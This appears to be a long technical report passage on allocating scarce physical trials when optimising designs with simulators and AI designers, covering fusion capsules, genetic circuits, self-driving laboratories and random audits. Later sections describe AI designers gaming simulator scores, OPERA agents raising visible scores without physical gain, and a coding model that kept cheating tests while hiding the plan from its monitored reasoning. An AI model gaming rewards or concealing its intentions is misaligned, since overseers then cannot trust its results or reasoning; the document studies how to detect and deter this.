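The bounds above assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions that matter. If every trial uses the same equipment, that assumption fails, and running more such trials doesn't help. Adrian Thompson demonstrated this in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996).

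Thompson used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The search loaded each candidate onto a real chip with rewirable connections and measured its output, so there was no simulator to exploit. With 50 candidates at a time, it ran for about 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 physical trials. The final circuit worked almost perfectly with only 100 of the chip's cells and without the clock that engineers would normally use for such a task.

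Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output in the ordinary way, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The design relied on physical properties of that particular patch of silicon. A quarter of a million trials didn't reveal this because they all used the same patch. In later work, Thompson scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and obtained circuits that worked over a much wider range of conditions.

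Volkswagen deliberately fitted its diesel cars to a test procedure. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW tested in the same way generally stayed near or below the limit on the road, so the excess did not come from the measurement method.

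In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More laboratory tests would have given the same reassuring result, however many were run. A single drive on an ordinary road could have exposed the problem, because a 15-fold excess is far larger than any plausible instrument error. An optimiser could find such a trick without any intent to deceive if the test conditions are easy to recognise and its score depends only on performance under them.

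### Working rules for a small set of trials

The most reliable protection is a sealed reserve of trials. By the formula above, ten untouched trials give a margin of 0.43, compared with 0.52 for 20 trials already used to answer ten yes-or-no questions. Sealing half of the 20 trials gives a smaller margin than using them all if the team asks six or more such questions. If the team changes the design after opening the reserve, it needs a new reserve.

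Engineers need detailed measurements to understand why a design failed, so the team should release those freely for development trials. If it must consult the reserve more than once, it should report only whether the design passed or failed, without scores or a list of failed conditions. It should also decide in advance how many failures will end the test.

The team should test each new design under freshly drawn conditions, as in any held-back test. A new design needs new trials anyway, so this often takes little more effort than repeating the old conditions. But even with fresh conditions, the best of many results is partly luck, so the team still needs to run further trials on the winning design.

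At least one of those trials should use a second test rig, with different instruments and preferably different people, as in Anthropic's protein test with two laboratories. If the design depends on a particular chip or a recognisable procedure, one trial on a second rig can reveal more than dozens on the original. If there is no second rig, as with full-scale fusion shots at NIF, the team can at least vary the batch of capsules and measure the yield with more than one kind of instrument.

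Finally, the team should log every use of every trial and what it revealed, including abandoned designs, settings tried while tuning the simulator, and queries from AI agents. The easiest way is to keep the results behind a program that answers and records queries, with one limit on queries shared by everyone. Without such a log, nobody can tell whether a design that passed 20 trials was the first candidate or the best of 50.

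## Dividing the trial budget

If a team seals away a trial, it cannot use that trial to find exploits, calibrate the simulator or compare designs. With a dozen trials, the team has to decide how many to use for each purpose and in what order, since each result can change which design is worth testing next.

### Optimising within a trusted region

An improvement in a cheap model does not guarantee an improvement in a more accurate one, as Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, points out. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1997), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, therefore let the optimiser search only a limited region around the current design, and check each step with the accurate model. The same method works with a physical trial as the check:

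1. The team shifts the simulator's predictions so that they match the measured result for the current design.
2. The optimiser finds the design with the highest predicted result inside the region.
3. The team builds and tests that design.
4. It divides the actual gain over the current design by the predicted gain.
5. If the ratio is high, the team moves to the new design and widens the region. If the ratio is middling, it moves but keeps the region the same size. If the ratio is low, it shrinks the region, and it stays where it was if the new design is no better.

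*Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) explains the last rule. A low ratio typically means that the region is too large, and the model should be more accurate closer to the current design.

Suppose a capsule with an inner layer 20 micrometres thick yields 3 MJ, and the simulator predicts an extra 0.25 MJ for every added micrometre. The team starts with a region of 2 micrometres on either side. It doubles this distance if the ratio is above 0.75 and halves it if the ratio is below 0.25.

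| Round | Current design | Region | Design tested | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 µm, 3.00 MJ | 18–22 µm | 22 µm | 0.50 MJ | 0.45 MJ | 0.9 | Move, widen to ±4 µm |
| 2 | 22 µm, 3.45 MJ | 18–26 µm | 26 µm | 1.00 MJ | −0.10 MJ | −0.1 | Stay, shrink to ±2 µm |
| 3 | 22 µm, 3.45 MJ | 20–24 µm | 24 µm | 0.50 MJ | 0.25 MJ | 0.5 | Move, keep ±2 µm |

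After three trials the team has a capsule that yields 3.70 MJ. If the team had allowed any thickness up to 40 micrometres, the optimiser would have picked 40, where the simulator predicts 8 MJ. The region limits how far an exploit can lead the search before a trial exposes it, though the optimiser can still exploit the simulator, as it did in round 2.

But the simple rule wastes information. In a fourth round the region would run from 22 to 26 micrometres, and the simulator would again rate 26 best, although the team already knows it is worse. A better version uses all the results so far to fit a correction to the simulator.

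Alexandrov and colleagues prove that their method converges from any starting design to a local optimum of the accurate model, or at least to a point where that model's slope is zero. Such proofs usually require the approximate model to match the accurate one in both value and slope at the current design, which a team with a few noisy trials cannot ensure. A local optimum may also be far worse than the best design.

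Noise is a problem because the ratio depends on a small difference between two measurements. If each measured yield has a standard deviation of 0.3 MJ, the ratio for a predicted gain of 0.5 MJ has a standard deviation of 0.85. The good step in round 1 would have a 22 per cent chance of a ratio below 0.25, and a step with no real gain would have a 19 per cent chance of a ratio above 0.75. For a predicted gain of 2 MJ, the standard deviation would be only 0.21. Larger steps are therefore easier to judge when trials are noisy, although the simulator is usually less reliable over longer distances.

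### A simulated fusion campaign

Humbird and Peterson (2022), in *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion*, tested a method that learns from every shot. They ran 2,000 simulations of a NIF experiment, varying four features of the laser pulse, and trained a neural network on the results. After each shot, they retrained the network's last layer on all the shots so far. For the next shot, they chose the design with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it might beat the best yield so far, counting any worse result as zero.

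Humbird and Peterson made each synthetic shot by randomly distorting the inputs and output of a network that imitates the simulator, then adding 5 per cent noise. This let them repeat the campaign many times with different versions of reality.

They compared the method with the usual practice of multiplying the simulated drive by adjustable factors. When such factors could fully correct the simulator, the usual practice did better for about the first six shots, but after 20 shots it had reached only about 80 per cent of the maximum yield, while the retrained network had reached 90 per cent. With more complicated distortions, the usual practice levelled off at about 70 per cent and a network trained on the shots alone at 85 per cent, while the retrained network again reached about 90 per cent.

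The abstract gives yields within 5 per cent of the maximum in fewer than 20 experiments, but the conclusion has "within 10%", which fits the main comparisons better. The 5 per cent figure comes from a test of how many shots to choose at random before optimising. The number of random shots made little difference, and with only two to four the method still reached 90 per cent of the maximum within 20 shots. The figures are for the highest observed yield, so noise may have raised them.

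Humbird and Peterson searched only near the best shot so far, but they resized the search region in the opposite way to a trust region. They shrank it after a large improvement, because a peak was probably close, and expanded it after a poor shot. A poor result may mean that the simulator is unreliable at that distance, which favors shrinking, or that the search is in the wrong place, which favors expanding. Shrinking after a poor result makes more sense if the simulator predicted well near the current design but poorly further away, as in the three rounds above.

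Real campaigns would probably be harder. The search had only four inputs, and the distorted simulator had the same underlying physics as the original, so no shot could fail because of an effect the simulator left out, such as that of the capsule's support tent. The 5 per cent noise was also small compared with the difference between NIF's two 2025 shots of the same target design.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Separating Learning from Search and Feedback in Budgeted Inverse Design*, offer further evidence for correcting predictions after each test. They searched for material structures with specified stiffness and conductivity, using up to 30 simulator calls per target in place of physical trials. In each batch of five calls, their search usually used three to refine structures it had already tested and two to try new ones. Replacing simple fits with neural networks made no detectable difference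 to the success rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ruled out a gain above 4.5 percentage points. Using each result to adjust the next design improved success with both kinds of prediction.

### What a cheap simulator costs in genetic circuits

Before spending trials on the designs a simulator ranks highest, a team would like to know how much worse they are than the best available design. The best design is usually unknown, but Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, studied a problem small enough to score every design. The designs were genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off so that a living cell carries out a logical operation, such as producing a signal only when two chemicals are present. Each switch is called a gate. Flynn used five published libraries of measured gates from two bacteria and yeast, and considered every choice of three or four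 gates in two layouts. A library of 20 gates allows 5,985 such choices, and all the libraries and layouts together give 21,362 designs.

The cheap simulator predicts the average strength of a circuit's signal when it is on and off. More detailed models, which serve as the reference, predict how well the signals separate in individual cells, how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and how quickly it responds. Flynn defines fidelity regret as

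regret = max *s*(*d*) − *s*(*d*cheap)

where *s* is the reference score, the maximum is over all designs *d*, and *d*cheap is the design that the cheap simulator ranks first. Dividing by the range of reference scores puts regret on a scale from 0, where the cheap simulator picked the best design, to 1, where it picked the worst. If reference scores run from 0 to 10 and the cheap simulator's choice scores 6, the regret is 0.4.

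Regret averaged 0.369 across 72 combinations of library, layout, circuit size and reference. It was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in six. The results depended heavily on what the reference measured. In the yeast library, regret averaged 0.113 for signal quality but 0.801 for growth. The low-compute simulator does not model the burden a circuit places on a cell, and across all libraries its choice typically ranked near the middle for growth, about where a random choice would.

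Checking only that each circuit performs the right logical operation did not help choose between designs, because every valid design passed. Choosing among them at random would give an expected regret of 0.541.

### Better search, worse circuits

Flynn also used language models to design circuits, without further training. When the models revised their designs using the low-compute simulator's scores, average regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. It also rose in an evolutionary search that fed the scores back, from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations.

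When the models only produced more designs and a program kept the one with the highest proxy score, regret did not rise similarly. It fell from 0.901 to 0.782 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed with Claude Opus 4.5, going from 0.880 to 0.885. But regret was high throughout these runs, so they don't show that withholding scores makes a search safe.

A further test indicates that the simulator's errors caused the rise. Flynn scored the same proposals against two references. For growth, where the design the simulator ranked first was poor, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search continued. For signal separation, where that design was the best, regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199. Better optimisers will therefore tend to increase regret when the simulator is bad and reduce it when the simulator is sound. Opus found the simulator's top-ranked design in 86 per cent of runs, compared with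 60 per cent for Haiku, and its average regret was 0.053 higher.

### Comparing remedies at the same cost

More accurate scores reduce regret but take longer to compute. In Flynn's model of computing time, scoring growth takes 2.2 times as long as a fast score, and scoring signal quality takes 67 times as long. Flynn gave eight methods the same two seconds of computing time, in 1,280 runs on two libraries. The table shows five of them. A score of 0 means the chosen design was as good as the design the fast simulator ranked highest, a negative score means it was worse, and 1 means it was the best possible.

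| Method | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, signal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Reference only | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |
| Learned correction, passive sampling | 0.770 | too costly | −0.479 | too costly |
| Learned correction, active sampling | 0.716 | too costly | −0.624 | too costly |
| Cautious choice from eight simulators | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |

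Using only the reference worked well when each score took a small enough share of the budget. For signal quality, the budget allowed only about 32 scores. In the yeast library, neither search program improved on its starting point with so few, and the results were worse than with the simulator that used less of the budget per score.

The corrections were learned from 64 designs scored by both the fast simulator and the reference. Choosing those designs actively, based on earlier results, worked no better than passive sampling. A correction can also fail on the designs that an optimiser selects. In the yeast library, a signal-quality correction fitted to the lowest-scoring 90 per cent of designs gave 34 per cent more error on the top 10 per cent than no correction.

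The cautious method varied the simpler simulator's parameters to make eight versions, and chose designs that did well even in the least favourable ones. The spread of the versions' predictions hardly tracked how far designs fell short, with a median absolute rank correlation of 0.094, so the method's assumption that the versions disagree most about disappointing designs had little support. All eight versions shared the original simulator's omissions. In a wider comparison of 608 cautious choices, 61 were better than the ordinary choice, 137 were worse and 410 made no difference.

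The best simple method was to re-score the cheap simulator's top designs with the reference and keep the one that scored best. Flynn measured its excess regret, the amount by which its regret exceeded the lowest achievable in each case. Spending 34 per cent of the budget on re-scoring gave an average excess regret of 0.016, compared with 0.305 for the cheap simulator alone and 0.034 for the reference alone.

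Re-scoring beat the simulator alone in 330 of 360 cases. Against the reference alone, it won 161 cases, tied 37 and lost 162, so its lower average regret came from smaller losses rather than more frequent wins. Another rule used some reference scores to estimate how well the two models agreed before deciding what to do. Its excess regret was 0.017, so the extra step gained nothing. In 63 cases, it would have made the wrong decision no matter how many scores it collected.

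Flynn chose the 34 per cent share using the same 360 cases and did not test it on a separate library. The 21,362 designs also do not account for gate order. When Flynn included order in eight cases, regret stayed above zero in all eight but changed by 0.273 on average, and in the worst case it fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The average of 0.369 is therefore a rough guide at best.

The reference is itself a model that combines laboratory measurements of separate gates, and nobody built the circuits to check it. The growth results also mix two problems, because the simulator predicts a signal while the designs are scored on growth. A team could avoid much of that regret by adding growth to its goals.

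The 34 per cent is a share of computing time, which quick scores and accurate scores both use. The result supports testing several leading designs before choosing one. It does not imply that a third of the physical trials in a fusion campaign should go to re-scoring, because simulations there use none of the trial budget. The team also needs trials to find good designs that the simulator ranked low.

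### When a trial repays its cost

A trial is worth running only if its result could change what the team does. Suppose a team has a proven design that yields 5 MJ and a new one that should yield 6 MJ but has a 30 per cent chance of exploiting a simulator error, in which case it would yield 2 MJ. Without a trial, the new design averages 4.8 MJ, so the team should keep the old one. With a conclusive trial, the team can use the new design if it works and the old one if not, for an average of 5.7 MJ. The trial therefore adds an average of 0.7 MJ to every later shot. If the proven design yielded 7 MJ, the team would keep it whatever the trial showed, so the trial would have no value for this decision.

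*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for operations that continue while the world changes. In one example, a shop orders stock using a simulator fitted to past sales. If it sells out, it can't tell whether customers would have bought more, so recalibrating the simulator on those sales may never correct it. To find out, the shop has to try a larger order, which will lose money if demand has not changed.

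Parikh and colleagues prove that no reliable test for such a hidden change is free. If each wrong action costs at least *c*, the expected loss when nothing has changed is at least

*c* × (1 − chance of a false alarm − chance of missing a real change)

For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of a miss, the minimum is 0.75*c*.

They then simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy earned more than about 3 per cent above the original simulator's plan. When unsold stock was expensive, recalibrating on ordinary sales was enough if demand shifted at only a few machines. If a hidden shift affected most machines, planned experiments on a sample of machines raised earnings by a median of 72 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for recalibration.

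When demand had not changed, the planned experiments usually cost about 2 per cent of earnings. Two methods that explored continually on all the machines lost 16 to 96 per cent. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and for estimating the cost, but when a broad shift was hidden, using its ranking to choose experiments did no better than choosing at random from the same list.

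These results come from one simulated business, and a fusion team choosing a capsule has no daily sales to lose. But if the team only fires capsules close to its current design, its data will have the same gap.

### Full-system and component trials

Testing single components, or running reduced-scale shots like those at Omega, can let a fixed budget cover more tests. These tests are especially useful for calibration, because they can measure an unknown such as opacity separately from the others.

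Component tests miss effects that arise only when parts work together. Flynn's growth model multiplies the effects of separate gates. If one gate slows growth to 90 per cent of normal and another slows it to 80 per cent, the model predicts 72 per cent for the two together. In a living cell, the gates draw on the same supply of energy and protein-making machinery, so together they may slow growth more than that. Measuring each gate more precisely would not reveal the difference. In a fusion target, separate tests of the capsule material and the laser could both succeed and still miss the damage done by the tent, which matters only when the capsule implodes.

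Smaller versions include more of these interactions but can change their strength. For example, a sphere with half the diameter has twice as much surface area relative to its volume, so it tends to lose heat faster. Other effects, such as some instabilities, may become serious only above a certain size. The team needs a model to account for these differences, and in Zhang's study of droplets, learned simulators handled a move to a new device worse than any other change.

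A team can measure what its cheaper tests miss by using their results to predict the outcome of a full-system trial before running it. Suppose component data predict a yield of 6 MJ, with a standard deviation of 0.3 MJ, and the full-system trial gives 4 MJ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 MJ. The gap is 3.4 times the combined standard deviation, so the parts probably interact in a way the model omits. More component tests would make the prediction more precise but would not close the gap. The team should use its next full-system trials to find the cause.

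### Twelve trials

Suppose a team has twelve full-scale trials, a well-tested capsule that yields 5 MJ, and a simulator that predicts about 7 MJ for several new designs. The table shows one way to divide the trials and two ways to adapt the plan. The numbers are illustrative, and no study has shown that this split is best.

| Use | Ordinary case | Noisy trials | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
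| Exploration | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Calibration | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Re-scoring leading designs | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sealed final test | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In the ordinary case, results vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 MJ. The team begins with three exploratory trials, two on designs where a second simulator disagrees with the first and one on a design chosen at random. It then tests three layer thicknesses, one at each end of the range and one in the middle, because it needs at least three to see whether the simulator's error follows a curve. Component tests could replace some of these.

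The team recalibrates the simulator on all six results and runs the optimiser again within the range those trials covered. It then tests the four leading designs once each. If their predicted yields are equal but their true yields vary with a standard deviation of 1 MJ, the design with the highest measured yield will on average be 0.92 MJ better than one picked at random.

The team freezes that design and uses the last two trials to confirm the improvement. If the team requires the two trials to average above 5.6 MJ, a design no better than the old one has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while one that really yields 7 MJ will almost certainly pass. But the team can learn very little about rare failures from two trials.

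If trials are noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 MJ, the same two-trial test would need an average above 7.3 MJ, and a design that really yields 7 MJ would pass only 41 per cent of the time. With five sealed trials, the required average falls to 6.5 MJ and the chance of passing rises to 72 per cent. The final test therefore takes three trials from other uses.

Re-scoring also becomes less valuable. Testing four designs once each now gains only 0.46 MJ on average, and testing three gains 0.38 MJ. Testing two designs twice each would gain even less, at 0.33 MJ. The exploratory trials should go where the simulators disagree by several megajoules, and the two calibration trials should go at the ends of the range. A third calibration trial in the middle would be unlikely to reveal a curve when the measurements are this noisy.

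Standard rules for allocating repeated tests among designs can divide a small budget poorly. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three designs whose average scores are 1, 2 and 3, where lower is better and each run has a standard deviation of 6. With 500 runs, the optimal split gives 44 per cent of them to the best design and 17 per cent to the worst. With 20 runs, the best design gets 10 per cent and the worst gets 55 per cent.

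A team could follow the second plan only if it already knew which design was best. Even then, the plan would pick the right design about 52 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as an equal split. The plan for 500 runs would pick it about 49 per cent of the time. An equal split is a sensible default when trials are few and noisy.

**A poor simulator.** If the team knows that its simulator leaves out important physics, tuning the simulator's parameters may only hide the problem. The second plan in the table's last column therefore moves all three calibration trials to exploration. The team picks three of the six exploratory designs from those that score highest in the simulator and three at random from the rest, then fits a correction to the results. It needs both groups because a correction fitted only to ordinary designs may fail on the top-scoring ones, as one did in the yeast library.

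A poor simulator can still help the team choose what to test. In the earlier batch of 1,000 designs, true values and simulator errors both had a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's top choice had an average true value of 2.3. If the errors were three times as large, that average would fall to 1.0. But if the team measured this poorer simulator's top ten designs perfectly, the best would have a true value of about 2.3, compared with about 1.5 for the best of ten designs picked at random. The shortlist loses this advantage if it fills with designs that exploit the simulator, and the random trials help protect against that.

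*Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes a simulator of this kind for Facebook's News Feed. Its predictions correlated with real test results but tended to exaggerate the effects of a change, and the errors grew as the system moved further from its existing settings. The errors also depended on which settings the team was tuning, so each project needed its own correction. Letham and Bakshy fitted one statistical model to many simulated results and a few real ones, and it predicted new real results more accurately than the real tests alone allowed. Each of their tests involved many users, though, so a fusion team would have to make the same kind of correction from much noisier data.

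## Using trial results to train an AI designer

In the plans above, the team uses the results of physical trials to choose which designs to test and to correct its simulator, but the AI designer stays the same. The team can also steer the designer by giving it the results to read before the next round, or train it by adjusting its weights so that it proposes more designs like those that did well. If the team trains it with reinforcement learning, each result serves as the reward.

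Once a trial's result has been used to train the designer, that trial is no longer held back. New trials on later designs still fairly measure how well the designer does on that test. But the designer has learned what the test detects as well as what works. If the reward depends on a neutron detector that reads too high for a certain type of capsule, training will favour that type. The team can expose this only with equipment whose readings have never contributed to the reward, as with any design that suits one test rig.

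### Laboratories that train or steer AI systems

In *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models*, Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues (2024) used laboratory measurements to train a language model that writes protein sequences. They wanted proteins that bind EGFR, a receptor that helps to drive many cancers. They first tuned the model on 500 relatives of EGF, the natural protein that binds the receptor. Three of six designs from this version bound. They then trained the model on binding results, and in the final round 16 of 22 designs bound. The best design of the campaign bound about nine times as tightly as EGF. They tested fewer than 100 designs in total.

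The final designs were new, so they are a fair test of whether the trained model could produce binders. But if both versions of the model had the same success rate, the final version would still lead by at least this much more than a quarter of the time by chance. The improvement in binding strength is more impressive, although the best of nearly 100 designs would usually beat the best of six even without training.

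*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a much larger project in which OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-5 looked for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria to make a protein without living cells. Robots at Ginkgo Bioworks mixed the recipes, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next, over six rounds. The paper gives the number of recipes tested as 29,527 in one passage and 36,000 in another, while its counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. It doesn't describe training GPT-5 on the results, but it says that experiments on this scale could support reinforcement learning.

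The best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 calculated from an earlier team's published results. It is hard to say how much of the saving came from the trial results, because after the third round Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet and the earlier team's paper.

The ranking of recipes also depended on the equipment. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates used for the main search. Another made the same amount in tubes but 0.72 in the plates. To see whether the gains extended to other proteins, Smith and colleagues used one of the leading recipes to make twelve. Six showed up on a standard gel, and a second test detected nine.

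*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a smaller project that compared steering by a language model with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method. A robot mixed dyes to match a target spectrum, in six campaigns of 48 rounds each. The language model needed fewer rounds, but six campaigns on one simple task are limited evidence.

In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents plan optical experiments in simulators. The team then froze the chosen procedures and ran them on real instruments without showing the agents the results. One procedure measured an object's shape by projecting patterns onto it. The trials confirmed its advantage over a standard method, as it used 60 per cent of the permitted projections on average in the main set-up, compared with 96 per cent for the standard method. A second procedure focused a laser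 into an array of spots. The target width was 0.50 units, and the spots were 0.59 units wide in the simulator but 0.67 on the real instrument.

Most laboratories are too slow to supply the many rewards that reinforcement learning needs. In *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal (2026) of Periodic Labs, which applies reinforcement learning to the physical sciences, names laboratory throughput as a bottleneck. Some researchers therefore train models on simulated experiments or predicted results. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trains a model to plan and analyse experiments in simulated laboratories, then tests it on 38 simulated laboratories not used in training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) rewards proposals for AI experiments by their predicted gains, using a predictor that draws on records of real experiments.

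These methods save trials, but they bring back the problem of designs that exploit the simulator, because the reward is again a simulator's score. The predictor in the second project could give high scores to proposals that repeated earlier ones, so its developers had to rank repeats below every valid new proposal.

Test results can also later become training data. Shanehsazzadeh used the 1,320 Claude protein designs as a held-back test, and Anthropic has published the binding data. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that ran the test, expects AI systems to learn from such data in the next phase of the field. If a later model trains on these results, its success on the same targets will be weaker evidence that it can design binders for new ones.

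### The arithmetic of random audits

Suppose a team rewards its AI designer with simulated scores, because it cannot afford to build every design. It audits some designs at random with physical trials. If an audit exposes an exploit, the design loses its reward and the designer pays a penalty. Let *h* be the reward for an honest design, *g* the reward for a gamed one, *a* the share of designs that the team audits, *d* the chance that an audit exposes the exploit, and *P* the penalty. Gaming is unprofitable on average if

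(1 − *ad*)*g* − *adP* < *h*

which rearranges to

*P* > (*g* − *h*)/(*ad*) − *g*

Suppose an honest design earns a reward of 1 and a gamed one earns 1.5. If the team audits a tenth of all designs and an audit catches 80 per cent of gamed ones, then 8 per cent of gamed designs lose their reward. For gaming to earn less on average than honest design, the added penalty for a caught design must exceed 0.5/0.08 − 1.5 = 4.75. If caught designs kept their reward of 1.5, the penalty would have to exceed 6.25.

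The table shows how the minimum penalty rises when audits are rarer or miss more exploits. The conditions in the last column are closer to those in fusion research, with ten shots a year and 3,000 simulated capsules.

| Chance that an audit catches the exploit | Minimum penalty, one design in ten audited | Minimum penalty, ten designs in 3,000 audited |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 186 |
| 40% | 11 | 374 |
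| 10% | 48.5 | 1,499 |

A penalty of 186 would rarely have any effect. The formula describes average rewards, but a designer in training learns from the rewards it receives. If a tenth of the 3,000 capsules are gamed and an audit catches 80 per cent of the gamed capsules it tests, there is a 43 per cent chance that the ten audits catch none. The designer would then get no sign that gaming is penalised, however large the penalty.

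Training can also push the designer from crude exploits towards subtle ones if audits rarely detect the subtle ones. Suppose the team audits a tenth of designs and sets the penalty at 5. A crude exploit that an audit detects 80 per cent of the time earns 0.98 on average, slightly less than an honest design. A subtle exploit that an audit detects 10 per cent of the time earns 1.44, or 1.04 if it raises the reward only to 1.1.

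Honest designs can also incur the penalty, since a sound capsule may fail because of a manufacturing flaw or poor laser delivery. If one in ten audits of honest designs wrongly reports an exploit, the penalty of 5 reduces the average reward for an honest design to 0.94. The crude exploit then earns a higher average reward again, unless the team raises the penalty above 5.57. But no penalty deters gaming if audits flag honest designs as often as gamed ones. If they flag honest designs more often, a larger penalty makes gaming more attractive.

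False alarms also teach the designer to propose cautious designs. An honest design that would earn a reward of 1.1 may be hard to build and fail 30 per cent of audits for that reason, which lowers its average reward to 0.92. A cautious design that earns 1 and never fails does better.

The team can reduce the risk of wrongly penalising a design by repeating a failed trial first. If false alarms are independent, requiring two failures cuts a 10 per cent false alarm rate to 1 per cent, though the repeats use up scarce trials. The team should also penalise a design only when measurements point to a specific simulator error, because a low yield alone does not show that the design exploited the simulator.

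### Whether penalties reduce exploits or hide them

When a team penalises exploits, its audits will usually catch fewer of them, but the drop can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs are gamed. Eighty use an obvious exploit that audits catch 90 per cent of the time, and 20 use a subtle one that audits catch 10 per cent of the time. If the team audits a tenth of the designs, it catches 7.4 gamed ones on average. Now suppose penalties eliminate the obvious exploit, but half the designs that would have used it switch to the subtle one. The average catch falls by 92 per cent, to 0.6, while the number of gamed designs falls by only 40 per cent, to 60.

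Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar effect in a coding model in March 2025. They penalised the model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat its tests. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed the plan.

Penalties can work well against a flaw that the team measures directly. When Stocco and colleagues rewarded their protein model for predicted similarity to a chosen enzyme, it wrote increasingly long sequences, which raised the score without making useful proteins more likely. Adding sequence length to the reward stopped this. In another task, they rewarded the model for sequences that a program assigned to the right class of enzyme. The share in that class rose from about 10 to 60 per cent, but the predicted structures became less plausible. Adding a measure of structural confidence to the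 reward corrected this. But each correction dealt only with a flaw the team had already noticed, and the structural confidence measure came from a prediction program that a model could also learn to exploit.

In *OPERA*, agents sometimes raised their visible score without improving the experiment. For example, they let light spill outside the intended region, which the score did not fully count. Xu and colleagues compared every result with a physical reference that the agents never saw. When agents received only the score, 39.5 per cent of their decisions raised it without physical gain. Also giving them a single number for all violations of physical conditions reduced this to 11.6 per cent, and reporting each violation separately reduced it to 2.3 per cent.

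The hidden reference showed that the reduction extended beyond the visible forms of exploitation. But the agents only read the violation reports and were not trained on them. If the team had trained them to lower the number of reported violations, they might have learned to avoid detection instead of committing fewer violations. A team that trains on audit results could also use a hidden reference, keeping one instrument or simulator out of the reward and using it only to check whether exploitation has really fallen.

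### Supervising the process

In *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argue for rewarding good work instead of good results. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had flown one before, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. To supervise an AI system in the same way, people divide a long project into short steps that make sense on their own, then demonstrate good steps and give feedback on the system's attempts.

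Some researchers give two main reasons against training AI systems on the outcomes of long projects. These outcomes are too expensive or too slow to collect in large numbers, and some can't be collected at all. Training on outcomes also gives a system an incentive to game the way they are measured, which becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

For a capsule design, reviewers could reward the AI designer for including the tent that supports the capsule in its simulations, repeating them with a finer mesh, investigating scores that seem too good, and stating predictions that a shot could refute. A physicist could review hundreds of proposals in the year it takes NIF to fire ten full-scale fuel shots. This method also avoids penalizing the designer for a manufacturing flaw, which does not change the quality of the design work.

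One version of the idea is now called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. Training rewards each step immediately, based on a reviewer's judgement of where it will lead and never on what happens later. An exploit that raises the final score therefore brings no extra reward unless the reviewer approves the step that creates it.

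The best-known evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a scoring model trained on feedback about each step was more reliable than one trained only on final answers, but adds that nobody knew how far this would carry over to other fields. Unlike a step in a mathematical argument, a prediction about whether a thin layer will break up can't be checked by logic alone.

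Reviewers can be wrong about the physics. A reviewer who didn't know how strongly the tent affects an implosion could have endorsed a careful simulation that left it out. A design with a 50 per cent forecast chance of ignition can also fail even if the reasoning behind it is sound. And because reviewers' approval is itself a score, an AI designer trained on it may learn to write steps that merely look convincing. Only physical trials can show whether the designs reviewers endorse work better than those they reject.

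The GPT-5 laboratory offers a rough test of reviews, although its reviewer was another language model. In the first three rounds, this reviewer scored each plan in the role of a laboratory head, and the team used the scores to choose which plans to run. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring plans. Results kept improving over the next two rounds, when the team chose valid plans at random. This doesn't prove that the reviews were useless, because the team changed several other things between rounds and ran only the plans it had selected, but it gives no reason to trust a reviewer that hasn't been tested against trial results.

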